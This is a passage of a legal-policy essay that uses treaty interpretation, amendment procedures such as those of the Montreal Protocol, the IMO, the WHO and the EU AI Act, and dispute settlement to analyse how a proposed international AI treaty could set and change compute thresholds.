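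The context is less helpful because it supports both readings. Another paragraph of Article II lists "data generation" among the methods used to create advanced models. This shows that the drafters saw it as part of building a model, but also that they could have named it in the definition at issue and did not. The treaty's purpose favours the Technical Body's reading, since training a weaker model on text written by a stronger one can pass on some of the stronger model's abilities, and ignoring this would leave a way around the limit.

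### What the parties later say and do

If the parties agree on what a treaty means, their view carries special authority because the treaty expresses their common will. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted thirteen conclusions on this subject in 2018. Georg Nolte, now a judge at the International Court of Justice, led the work. The UN General Assembly took note of the conclusions and brought them to governments' attention in *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019).

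The conclusions call later agreement and practice "authentic means of interpretation". All the parties must agree, but their agreement needs no particular form and need not be legally binding. Practice can come from any branch of government, and even from fairly junior officials if the government can be expected to know what they are doing. The International Law Commission explains that these means are not conclusive by themselves and that an interpreter must weigh them together with the text, the context and the purpose. The parties can, however, also make a binding agreement about meaning.

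Suppose that for three years every party leaves synthetic data out of the FLOP estimates it submits, and that American and Chinese inspectors approve the runs knowing this. This practice would be strong evidence that the definition excludes synthetic data. If the Technical Body then ruled the opposite, it would have trouble presenting that ruling as an interpretation.

In 1960 the International Court of Justice relied on practice to settle a similar question about counting. The treaty creating the United Nations' shipping organisation reserved places on its safety committee for the eight "largest ship-owning nations", without specifying how to measure them. Ships registered in a country can belong to foreigners, so the list depended on whether one counted registered tonnage or ownership by nationals. The Court noted that the organisation used registered tonnage when it applied other clauses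 of the same treaty, and adopted that measure. Its choice helped decide which countries got a seat, although the number of reserved places stayed at eight.

Practice can go further than this. The 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation does not appear to require charter flights to get permission before landing on the way to their destination. The International Law Commission reports that governments demanded permission anyway, and that the convention's parties now generally accept that it requires this. This is hard to distinguish from a new duty, except that the parties accepted it. For such cases, the Commission's conclusions set out a presumption that parties mean to interpret a treaty, not amend it, and add that states have not generally recognised a power to amend by practice alone.

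### Who can give a binding answer

Everyone who applies a treaty, including ministries, inspectors and national courts, has to interpret it. An authoritative interpretation is different because the parties are legally bound to accept it.

The classic statement on who can give an authoritative interpretation comes from the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1923 opinion in *Question of Jaworzina*. Poland and Czechoslovakia disagreed about their frontier near Jaworzina, in the Tatra mountains. The Conference of Ambassadors, which represented the main Allied powers after the First World War, had fixed a line in July 1920, but Poland maintained that the stretch at Jaworzina was still open. The Court advised that the 1920 decision had settled it. The Court described it as an established principle that the right to interpret a legal rule authoritatively belongs "solely to the person or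 body who has power to modify or suppress it".

Under the Jaworzina principle, whoever has the power to change a rule can also give a binding interpretation of it. In an ordinary treaty, that is all the parties together, since only they can change the text for everyone. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can amend any article with effect for all parties, so the United States and China could also decide between them what counts as a training run, and France would have to accept their answer.

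The Technical Body's position is less clear because the draft does not say whether it can change definitions itself. If it can only propose changes, its ruling on synthetic data is an opinion until the Council adopts it. If it can change definitions itself, subject to a veto, it would also have a good claim to interpret them.

States can also expressly grant a power of interpretation, even to a body that cannot amend the treaty. Three economic agreements do this in different ways.

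| Agreement | Who interprets | Votes needed | Does the result bind a state that disagreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund, Article XXIX | Executive Board, with an appeal to the Board of Governors | A majority of weighted votes in the Executive Board | Yes |
| World Trade Organization, Article IX:2 | Ministerial Conference or General Council, where every member has a seat | Three quarters of the members | Yes |
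| North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), Article 1131(2) | Free Trade Commission, made up of ministers from the three countries | Agreement of all three | The case does not arise |

The Fund's Executive Board used its power of interpretation in 1946, at American request. When Congress approved membership, it told the American representatives to ask whether the Fund could lend for purposes such as reconstruction or armaments. The Board replied that the Fund could give only temporary help with certain balance-of-payments deficits. This interpretation reassured a worried legislature by fixing a narrow meaning soon after the country joined. But the Board also approves the loans, so it judges the extent of its own powers. A member can appeal within three months, but the appeal goes to a committee of the Fund's governors, and overturning the committee's decision takes 85 percent of the votes.

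The WTO's clause gives the membership exclusive authority to adopt interpretations by a three-quarters majority, but bars members from using that authority to undermine the separate amendment procedure. The drafters evidently expected that members might be tempted to rewrite the rules and call the result an interpretation. In practice the required majority has been the greater obstacle, and members adopted no interpretations under the clause in the organisation's first twenty-five years.

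The best-known dispute over whether a body had interpreted a treaty or changed it arose under NAFTA. The agreement, in force from 1994 to 2020, guaranteed foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment" and let them bring claims before arbitrators. In April 2001 the arbitrators in *Pope & Talbot v. Canada*, a case brought by an American timber company, interpreted this as requiring more than the minimum under customary international law. On 31 July the Free Trade Commission issued a note saying that the phrase required no more than that minimum. Under the agreement, the Commission's interpretations were binding on arbitrators.

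The *Pope & Talbot* arbitrators had not yet decided on damages. In 2002 they wrote that they would call the note an amendment if they had to choose, but they didn't have to, because they found that Canada had breached even the lower standard. Later tribunals generally accepted the note as binding.

All three governments had agreed to the note, so none could complain that it infringed their sovereignty. The complaint came from a company whose case was already under way when the interpretation changed. The French laboratory would be in much the same position if a ruling on synthetic data came halfway through its run, but France would also have a complaint because it has no seat on the body that makes the final decision.

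### Bodies without a power to bind

Most treaty bodies have no express power to interpret their treaty. Many treaties have a conference where the parties review how the treaty is working. According to the UN General Assembly's text of the 2018 conclusions, the legal effect of the conference's decisions depends mainly on the treaty itself. A decision counts as a later agreement about the treaty's meaning only if it expresses "agreement in substance between the parties". Adoption by consensus, with no party objecting, is not enough by itself.

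The International Court had taken a similar approach in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan was using such permits for a programme that planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year. Australia sued, and New Zealand intervened in support. Both relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, where the convention's member states meet, to argue that the convention allowed killing for research only when non-lethal methods were inadequate.

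The judges answered that the two countries overstated the legal significance of the resolutions. Many had passed without the support of all the parties, notably Japan, so they were not evidence that the parties agreed on what the convention meant. The resolutions that passed by consensus called only for governments to consider whether other methods were feasible.

Japan still lost, by twelve votes to four, because its programme's design was not reasonable for its stated scientific aims. The judges held that Japan's duty to cooperate with the Whaling Commission required it to give due regard to the Commission's recommendations, and they found little sign that it had seriously studied non-lethal methods. Non-binding resolutions can therefore affect how a court judges a state's conduct.

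Expert committees have a weaker claim to interpret a treaty than conferences do, because they are not made up of the parties. Under the 2018 conclusions, an expert body's statement may prompt or record an agreement among the parties, but a government's silence is not presumed to mean that it accepts the statement. Silence in response to another party's practice is riskier, because it can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. A French government that disliked a ruling on synthetic data would be wise to object promptly, especially once other parties began to apply it.

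### The right to strike

In May 2026, it became clearer how much an objection achieves. The International Labour Organization (ILO) brings together governments, employers and workers. Its Convention No. 87, adopted in 1948, protects the right to form trade unions, and 158 countries have ratified it, according to PBS's *International Court of Justice says workers' right to strike is protected*. The convention does not mention strikes.

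The ILO's Committee of Experts gradually came to interpret Convention No. 87, on freedom of association, as including a right to strike. In 1959 the committee saw a "possibility" that banning strikes would breach the convention, and by 1992 it considered that the right of unions to organise their activities included strikes. In 1989 employers began to contest both this interpretation and the committee's authority to interpret the convention at all. In 2012 employers and workers could not agree on which countries' violations to discuss, so the conference committee responsible for discussing them discussed none. The ILO's Governing Body referred the question of the right to strike to the International Court of Justice in November 2023, only the second time the organisation had asked a court to interpret a labour convention.

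By ten votes to four, the International Court of Justice, in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), answered that the convention protects the right to strike. It reasoned in these steps:

1. Silence in a treaty does not exclude a subject unless the text, context and purpose point that way.
2. The convention gives unions the right to organise their "activities", and a strike is an activity in the ordinary sense of the word.
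3. Strikes are one of the main ways workers defend their interests, which fits the convention's purpose.
4. Most parties accepted the experts' reading, but several had opposed it, so there was no later practice establishing agreement under Article 31.
5. Two widely ratified human rights treaties support the reading, and one of them protects strikes expressly. All but eight of the parties to Convention No. 87 have joined that one.
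6. The drafting history was inconclusive, but the practice of the majority and the views of the supervisory bodies confirmed the result under Article 32.

Opposition kept the majority's practice from counting as agreement at the fourth step, but it had almost no effect on the outcome. Japan, Switzerland, Bangladesh and Costa Rica had all argued in the proceedings that Convention No. 87 does not protect strikes. The judges still used the majority's practice as a supplementary means of interpretation, and they treated the two human rights treaties as evidence of a "common understanding" among the parties to the convention.

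Judge Tomka, dissenting, thought the convention protected the formation and internal running of unions but not any particular form of economic action. Judge Xue called the opinion "human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation" (Mishra, 2026, *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*). Some who welcome the outcome share part of this concern. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, argues that leaving strikes out would have made the convention's main aim illusory, but that the judges should have given reasons more consistent with state consent.

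The opinion is not binding, and it does not settle how far the right extends or under what conditions workers may exercise it. The ILO's Governing Body was due to consider its response to the opinion in November 2026.

A court that followed this approach could well accept the Technical Body's ruling over French objections if most other parties had applied it for years. The MIRI draft would leave the court less room for interpretation, however. "Activities" is a broad, undefined term, while the draft defines a training run in technical terms, and the laboratory can point out that generating text does not meet that definition.

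### Do expert bodies overreach?

Critics of the UN's human rights committees have long made the same complaint as the employers at the ILO. Each committee consists of independent experts who monitor one treaty and can comment on what it requires. Critics say the committees use this limited role to create obligations. In 2002, for example, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights derived a right to water from a treaty that never mentions water. No government had explicitly ratified such a right, and voters can't remove the experts. The comments are not binding, but advocates and judges cite them as though they were.

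The ILO dispute added an argument about who was authorised to interpret conventions. In 2013 the employers' group pointed out that the ILO's constitution gives this power to the International Court, and that the Committee of Experts' mandate did not mention interpretation. They wanted the Committee's reports to carry a notice that its views were neither authoritative nor binding.

Defenders reply that nobody can monitor a treaty without deciding what it requires. Human rights treaties are written in general terms, and governments that chose those terms and then set up a committee to supervise compliance must have expected the committee to specify what they mean. Governments also remain free to disagree. The International Court of Justice has said that it may give "great weight" to such a body's interpretation, for the sake of clarity, consistency and legal certainty, but is "in no way obliged"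 to follow it.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026) describes the judges' disagreement over how much weight to give the ILO experts' position. Judge Bhandari preferred "due weight", assessed case by case, because the ILO's supervisory bodies are less like courts than the human rights committees are. Judge Tomka objected that states had persistently contested the experts' position. He also noted that the Governing Body had removed a question about the experts' authority from its request, and thought the majority had answered it anyway.

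The defence is convincing as long as the experts only give advice. A government that rejects a committee's view on water may face criticism but can keep its policy. Tomka's objection shows how governments can gradually lose this freedom, since a non-binding view gains legal force once a court gives it great weight.

This defence would not work for an AI treaty on the MIRI model, because a French government that rejected the Technical Body's reading of "training run" and let the laboratory continue could face sanctions or, as a last resort, an attack on the hardware.

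### Testing the dividing lines

No test cleanly separates interpretation from lawmaking. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who prepared much of the Vienna Convention, called treaty interpretation "to some extent an art, not an exact science" (quoted in Gupta 2026, *Can the ILO Interpret Differently?*). Three tests are still in common use, and they give different results for the MIRI draft.

One test is whether the words can bear the meaning that the body gives them. A cut in the threshold clearly fails, because 10^24 cannot be read as 8.9 × 10^23. The cut is lawmaking, and it is valid only because Article IV expressly lets the Technical Body modify the thresholds. The ruling on synthetic data is a closer case. The words easily cover text that the model in training generates and learns from in a continuous loop, but they must be read much more loosely to cover text that a separate model wrote months earlier.

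This test works badly when the words are vague, because vaguer text lets a body do more without going beyond the text's possible meanings. Article II defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that "substantially increase the risk" of someone creating superintelligence, and a body could plausibly apply that definition to most machine learning research.

A second test is whether a change serves the treaty's purpose. This test permits far too much, because the draft exists to prevent superintelligence and almost any tightening serves that purpose, whether through a lower number, a wider count or a longer list of dangerous activities. The purpose also depends on how broadly one describes it. Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps partly because they avoid disputes over "differing interpretations of qualitative language". If Article IV is meant to give certainty, a surprising new way of counting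 defeats its purpose, even if it makes the world safer.

The third test is whether a decision was foreseeable at ratification. This comes closest to what worries a parliament, but it does not separate interpretation from lawmaking. Lower thresholds are entirely foreseeable but are still new law. A ruling on synthetic data is somewhat foreseeable, since the draft mentions data generation and developers were already using synthetic data in 2025, though a parliament that read the definition carefully might have concluded that no such ruling would come. A parliament would know that the list of dangerous activities was going to change, but not how.

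The text has to come first, because a decision that the words do not allow is not an interpretation, however useful or predictable it may be. The treaty's purpose can then help to choose between the meanings that the words do allow. Foreseeability affects how meaningful a state's original consent was, and therefore whether its parliament should have approved the treaty. On this view, the Technical Body could count text that a model generates during its own training, but to count text from a separate model, it would need the Council to approve a change of definition.

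The clause on dangerous activities does not fit this scheme, because it lets the Technical Body's work modify the term as well as elaborate it. Modifying the term amounts to making law, and the clause states no procedure or limit for doing so. Article I bars parties from permitting activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement", so a longer description could widen the ban. A government that wanted to know what it was joining could ask the drafters to delete "modified". It could also ask for an annex listing which operations count towards the FLOP total, and for a sentence like the WTO's that bars using interpretation to get around the amendment procedure.

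## International bodies that already change binding limits

For decades, states have let international bodies change binding limits on things as different as nerve agents and aircraft engines. Nearly all of these procedures give some protection to a state that opposes a change. Often the state can opt out through tacit acceptance, under which a change binds each party unless it objects within a set time. Where a state can't opt out, the change usually needs broad support or can concern only a narrow subject.

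| Body and treaty | Who votes, and the majority | Delay | Can a party opt out? | One decision and its result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting of the Parties, Montreal Protocol, Article 2(9) | All parties; consensus if possible, otherwise two thirds, including majorities of both developing and other countries | Six months after official notice | No | 1995: tighter cap on HCFCs, binding on all parties from August 1996 |
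| UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, 1961 drug convention | 53 elected states; simple majority | None once a party receives notice | No, but it can request a review by the UN's Economic and Social Council | 2020: cannabis left the strictest schedule but stayed under control |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XV (technical annexes) | Executive Council of 41 recommends; the change passes if no party objects within 90 days, otherwise all parties decide, by two thirds if necessary | 180 days after notice of approval | No | 2019: Novichok nerve agents joined the most tightly controlled list, from June 2020 |
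| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Council of 36 states; two thirds, unless a majority of all parties disapproves | About three months, or longer if the Council decides | Yes, except over the high seas | 2017: first carbon dioxide standard for aeroplanes; the US issued matching rules in 2021 |
| UN Security Council, Article 25 of the UN Charter | 15 states; nine votes and no veto by a permanent member | None | No | 2001: all states had to criminalise the financing of terrorism, and many passed new laws |
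| World Health Assembly, International Health Regulations | All members of the World Health Organization (WHO); simple majority, in practice consensus | 12 months after notice | Yes, within ten months | 2024: new "pandemic emergency" alert; the US rejected it |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO), air pollution rules | Parties to those rules; two thirds of those voting | At least 16 months | Yes | 2026: stricter exhaust limits in the North-East Atlantic, in force from September 2027 |

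### Changes that bind every party

The Montreal Protocol (1987) limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 2(9) lets the parties change how much of a listed chemical each state may make or use, and how fast it must stop. The article requires six months' notice of any proposed change and allows a vote only after all efforts at consensus have failed, according to the text published by METI, Japan's trade ministry. Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

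The 1995 decision concerned HCFCs, which temporarily replaced the more harmful CFCs in refrigerators. A developed country's cap was its HCFC consumption in 1989 plus a percentage of its CFC consumption that year. The parties cut the percentage from 3.1 to 2.8, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. This lowered the cap by 300 tonnes for a country that had used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) notified governments that the change would take effect for all of them on 5 August, and no state had to ratify it.

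An earlier adjustment went much further. In 1987 the parties had promised only to halve their use of the main CFCs. At their second meeting, in London in 1990, they changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000. The change also bound states that had ratified only the halving. This adjustment is the first entry in the UN Environment Programme's list, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had already announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

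The parties also agreed in London to change the voting rule. Under the original text, a two-thirds vote counted only if the parties in favor accounted for at least half of all consumption, so the largest users could together block a change. The amendment published by UNEP replaced this consumption requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest.

The UN drug conventions give most of their parties less say. Only the 53 states with a seat on the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can vote, but their decisions bind more than 180. Under the 1961 convention, the Commission can only accept or reject a change that the WHO recommends. In December 2020 it voted by 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from the schedule for especially dangerous drugs with little medical use. China and Russia voted against the change, but it had little effect on them because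 cannabis remained on another schedule and any state may keep stricter rules at home. A state that lost a vote on tightening controls could not keep its looser rules, although US drug law requires a domestic step before the Commission's decision becomes an American ban. Under the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances, a change needs the votes of two thirds of the Commission's members, and a state can refuse some of the new controls in exceptional circumstances.

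The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its annexes, but only on administrative or technical matters. The procedure covers all changes to the list of chemicals and excludes the rules on surprise inspections requested by another party. An objecting state cannot veto a listing, but it can force a debate among all the parties. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed listing such agents, and Russia made its own proposal. The matter went to the full conference of parties, which adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, the first change to the list since the convention took effect in 1997.

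Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. This was close to legislating for the whole world. If the Council found that large AI training runs threatened international peace, it could probably order every UN member to stop them, even without an AI treaty. Any of the five permanent members could veto the order, and courts have sometimes reviewed how governments carry out such decisions.

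ICAO's standards are formally easier to avoid. A state that finds one impracticable can notify the organisation and apply its own rule. But other countries need not recognise an aircraft's certificate if it falls below the minimum standard, so an airline can lose its foreign routes when its state opts out.

### The United States and the health regulations

The International Health Regulations set out what 196 states must do to detect and report outbreaks. On 1 June 2024 the World Health Assembly amended them by consensus, with the Biden administration's support. The amendments created a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency", which the WHO's Director-General can declare. They also set up a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries and a committee to help states carry out the regulations.

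The WHO notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024, so they had until 19 July 2025 to reject them. By then the United States had a new president and was leaving the WHO. On 18 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the United States rejected the amendments. They said that the wording was vague and that the amendments threatened American sovereignty and risked censorship. They also said the amendments would have bound the United States despite its departure from the WHO.

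The sovereignty objection that the WHO could have ordered lockdowns or vaccination is weak, because the regulations define the Director-General's recommendations as non-binding advice and the amendments left that unchanged. The complaint about censorship has some basis in the text, since states must develop the capacity to address misinformation and the amendments do not specify how. That duty is broad enough for a government to worry about how an international committee might later interpret it.

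The opt-out worked as its designers intended. A new government rejected a change that its predecessor had supported, and the amendments took effect for most other states in September 2025. However, amendments adopted in 2022 under the same procedure had cut the time allowed for rejection from eighteen months to ten, which is short for a country whose parliament has to debate each change. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that cut and kept the longer period.

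The health regulations still work after such an opt-out because other states benefit from reporting outbreaks to one another. A similar opt-out would make a compute threshold unworkable, since other countries would have little reason to stay under it if American laboratories did not.

### The shipping emissions fight

The IMO, the UN agency for shipping, switched to tacit acceptance because explicit acceptance had failed. Under a 1960 treaty on safety at sea, two thirds of the parties had to explicitly accept an amendment, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever got that many acceptances.

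MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, counts silence as acceptance. According to the IMO, the parties normally have at least ten months to object after they adopt a change to the treaty's air pollution rules. The change fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected.

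The parties can instead choose to require explicit acceptance when they adopt a change. The change then enters into force only after two thirds of the parties, with half of the world's shipping tonnage, have notified the IMO that they accept it, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.

The choice between tacit and explicit acceptance can determine whether a change takes effect. The air pollution rules have 108 parties. Suppose that 60 accept a change, 10 object and 38 do nothing, and that the objectors have few ships. The change would bind 98 states under tacit acceptance but none under explicit acceptance, which would require 72 parties to accept it.

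In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would make large ships move to cleaner fuels each year or pay into an international fund for emissions above set limits. gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* reports that 63 countries voted in favour and 16 against. The same split would have met the two-thirds requirement for formal adoption, which the parties planned for October.

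The United States set out to prevent that. In August its government condemned a tax "levied by an unaccountable UN organization", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Administration Slams UN Climate Framework as a Carbon Tax* (2025). Four days before the October meeting, it threatened sanctions against countries that voted for the framework, as AFP's *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax* (2025) reported. Mcarthur's *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2025) reports that it was also considering visa restrictions.

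If the United States had waited and used the opt-out to object, its shipowners would have gained little protection. MARPOL treats a state that declines an amendment as a non-party for that amendment, and ports must not treat such a state's ships more favourably than others. An American ship calling at Rotterdam would probably have faced the charge anyway. To avoid it, the United States had to stop the framework from being adopted.

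At the October meeting, some states proposed explicit acceptance. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, reports that many members supported this while others insisted that the IMO follow its usual procedure. The framework's fixed dates were based on entry into force after sixteen months. Explicit acceptance might have taken years, so some duties could have applied retroactively. The drafters left both procedures in the text as options. Before anyone could vote on them, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 to 49 with 21 abstentions.

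Supporters of the framework could not be sure of winning a vote on adoption either. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* notes that they saw a risk of winning without enough authority, since states with more than half of the world's tonnage could still overturn the result. A ship's tonnage counts toward the state whose flag it flies, so Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have much more weight than the United States and are obvious targets for pressure.

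The framework made no progress towards adoption in 2026. A working group ended in November without an agreed text. Several delegations now argued that mandatory payments fell outside MARPOL's air pollution rules, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported. That would make the framework ultra vires (beyond the powers the treaty gives). The IMO's lawyers had advised that the rules could include payments if the parties decided to include them.

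On 4 December the committee closed without reconvening the adjourned session. Member states instead agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the outline's rules would enter into force in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline as weaker in several ways. For example, companies could meet their targets by investing in green shipping projects and keeping the returns. Most states, including the EU, China and Brazil, still preferred the original framework. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote, arguing that forcing one at the expense of unity would complicate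 implementing the rules later.

The parties still use tacit acceptance. The October 2025 package had also included stricter limits on ship exhaust in the North-East Atlantic. The parties removed these limits from the package and adopted them separately by 1 May 2026, according to IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026), with entry into force sixteen months after that date. Those limits require cleaner fuel in one region, whereas the framework would have charged ships worldwide and changed the market for oil.

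### The EU's power to change its own threshold

The closest existing power to the one in the MIRI draft belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and its developer therefore has extra duties, which include testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

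Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware. It would do so by a delegated act, a legal instrument that lets it change details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The AI Office, which would prepare the change, is part of the Commission. The steps are in Article 97:

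1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit.
3. Each has three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold enters into force and binds companies throughout the EU.

Parliament can block the act by a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720. The Council can do so by a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of states and their populations. France could not block a new threshold alone or opt out of it. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution objects.

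Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a law delegate only its "non-essential elements" and requires it to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on border patrols at sea because they involved political choices that belonged to the legislature.

A technical detail can also be an essential element of a law. In 2018, in a case brought by the manufacturer Dyson, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's regulation on energy labels for vacuum cleaners. The parent law required labels to show energy consumption during use, but the Commission had based them on tests with empty dust containers, which favoured models that lose suction as they fill. The court found that this test method disregarded an essential element of the parent law.

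If the Commission had good technical reasons, cutting the threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP would very likely be lawful. A cut to 10^21 would be much more doubtful, because the higher tier, which the legislature meant for the most capable models, would then cover many ordinary ones. The Commission certainly could not turn the threshold into a ban. The MIRI draft has no equivalent of the essential-elements rule, so the Director-General could make either cut without considering whether it changed the nature of the agreement.

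The EU can delegate this much because it has institutions an ordinary treaty body lacks. Voters elect its Parliament directly, companies can challenge its acts in its courts, and its regulations apply in member states without national legislation. The AI Act is therefore good evidence that a legislature can leave a FLOP threshold to a supervised executive body. It is weaker evidence that rival states would accept such a body, since neither the United States nor China belongs to the EU.

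### How much have states really delegated?

Critics of international organisations have long described such powers as a threat to self-government. In 2000 Senator Jesse Helms told the Security Council that Americans saw the UN trying to become the central authority of a new order of global laws. In *The Myth of International Delegation*, Guzman and Landsidle (2008) looked for examples that would justify this fear and found very few. They used Bradley and Kelley's broad definition of delegation, so that nobody could accuse them of excluding examples by definition, and then examined how much authority each body actually had.

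They count the EU and the Security Council as major delegations, but regard both as products of unusual circumstances after the Second World War. Elsewhere they find narrow technical powers or voting rules that nobody uses. They cite the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who found that none of the nearly one hundred agreements in a sample let a third party make additional rules, while seven let the member states themselves do so. They also argue that tacit acceptance is hardly delegation if a state can object, and that a state outvoted on something important can usually leave.

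This is convincing as a general picture, and the events of 2025 and 2026 largely support it. Neither the health organisation nor the shipping organisation acted like a world government. The United States opted out of the health amendments by sending a notice, and it helped stop the shipping framework even though most members wanted it.

Guzman and Landsidle are less persuasive about the Montreal Protocol. They note that the parties had made every adjustment by consensus. But a state that expects to lose a vote may join the consensus to get better terms, so the voting rule can matter even if no vote is held. They also write that an adjustment applies only to a state that has already agreed to ban the chemical. That was not true in 1990, when the parties turned a commitment to halve CFCs into a ban. The cannabis vote is another exception, because a two-vote majority changed a binding schedule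 for every party.

Confidence in the right to object also depends on what happens to a state that uses it. A government can reject an amendment to international health rules with few immediate consequences. A state that objects to a new shipping rule may find that its vessels still have to follow it in foreign ports. Objecting to an AI threshold could have more serious consequences if the other members stopped selling the country chips.

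Guzman and Landsidle's finding that delegation has been rare and narrow suggests that governments have seldom trusted an international body with decisions of this importance. It does not show that a broad new delegation would be safe. A sceptical senator could accept the finding and cite it as a reason to vote against the MIRI draft.

### Which precedents carry over to AI

The 1990 decision on CFCs is the best precedent for lowering a threshold repeatedly without new ratification each time. The parties had agreed on the purpose, tied changes to regular scientific assessments, and limited adjustments to chemicals already on the list. An AI treaty could copy these features. But CFC producers expected to sell substitutes, and a company barred from training a larger model has no obvious substitute to sell. The companies that would lose most are also among the most valuable in the United States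 and China.

The shipping case is a better guide to how a leading state behaves when a limit is expensive. The United States threatened the voting states rather than treat the voting rules as binding on its diplomacy, and its allies in the dispute challenged the procedure that would have counted silence as consent. An AI body in which the United States could lose a vote would face the same pressure, probably with more at stake.

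The American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft avoid that problem. For the other parties, the arrangement resembles the Security Council, whose decisions bind countries without a seat. Weighted voting would be less blunt. MARPOL lets states with half of the world's shipping tonnage block a change, and the Montreal Protocol once gave similar weight to the largest consumers of the chemicals it controls. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power, the United States could probably block a change alone, but China might lose its veto.

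Whichever states hold a veto, the treaty has to specify whether their silence counts as consent. The MIRI draft leaves this open for ordinary threshold changes, but after an emergency cut, the old limit returns if those states stay silent. A similar choice, between explicit and tacit acceptance, helped to paralyse the IMO in October 2025.

The delays in existing treaty bodies would be awkward for AI limits. Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, after MARPOL's sixteen months, a training run at the old limit would match one about 4.3 times as large (3^(16/12)) on the day of the vote. After the Montreal Protocol's six months, the factor would be about 1.7. A treaty body could allow for this by voting in advance on a schedule of future cuts, as the ozone parties did, although a schedule can't anticipate a sudden jump in efficiency.

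The precedents give little support to the emergency power in the MIRI draft, under which the Director-General could order France to stop a training run that was lawful the day before. None of the seven treaty procedures in the table lets one official change a binding limit. The head of the WHO can declare a pandemic emergency alone, but can then only recommend what governments should do.

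## Who settles disputes, and how that shapes sovereignty

If the Director-General ordered a French laboratory to stop a training run and France believed the order exceeded the treaty, France's objection would have little effect unless someone had the authority to rule on it. A settlement mechanism is an agreed way of deciding such disputes. Some mechanisms leave the outcome to the governments involved, and others let outsiders impose one.

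### From consultation to judgment

| Mechanism | What outsiders do | Does the result bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Nothing; the governments talk | Only if they reach an agreement | Required before a lawsuit at the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Mediation | Suggest terms | Only if both sides agree | The Vatican, between Argentina and Chile over the Beagle Channel, 1979–84 |
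| Inquiry | Establish the facts | Usually not | Report on Russian warships that fired on British trawlers, 1905 |
| Conciliation | Investigate and recommend a settlement | No | Sea boundary between Australia and Timor-Leste, 2016–18 |
| Arbitration | Decide, as judges appointed for the case | Yes | Britain paid the United States $15.5 million for damage by warships built in Britain, 1872 |
| Court | Decide, as permanent judges | Yes | Judgments of the International Court of Justice |

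A treaty can oblige a state to take part in dispute settlement even if the result does not bind it. Australia objected to conciliation with Timor-Leste, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required it to attend. Australia could still have rejected the recommendations.

Without such a promise, no state has to use any of these mechanisms. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1923) applied this rule in a dispute over Eastern Carelia, a Russian region next to Finland. Under the 1920 peace treaty of Dorpat, Finland had returned two communes to Russia. Finland said Russia had promised the Carelians autonomy in exchange. Russia said it had mentioned their autonomy only for information and that Carelia was an internal matter. The Council of the League of Nations asked the Court for an advisory opinion on whether Russia had a binding obligation. Russia did not belong to the League,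 and its foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, telegraphed that the proceedings were "without legal value either in substance or in form".

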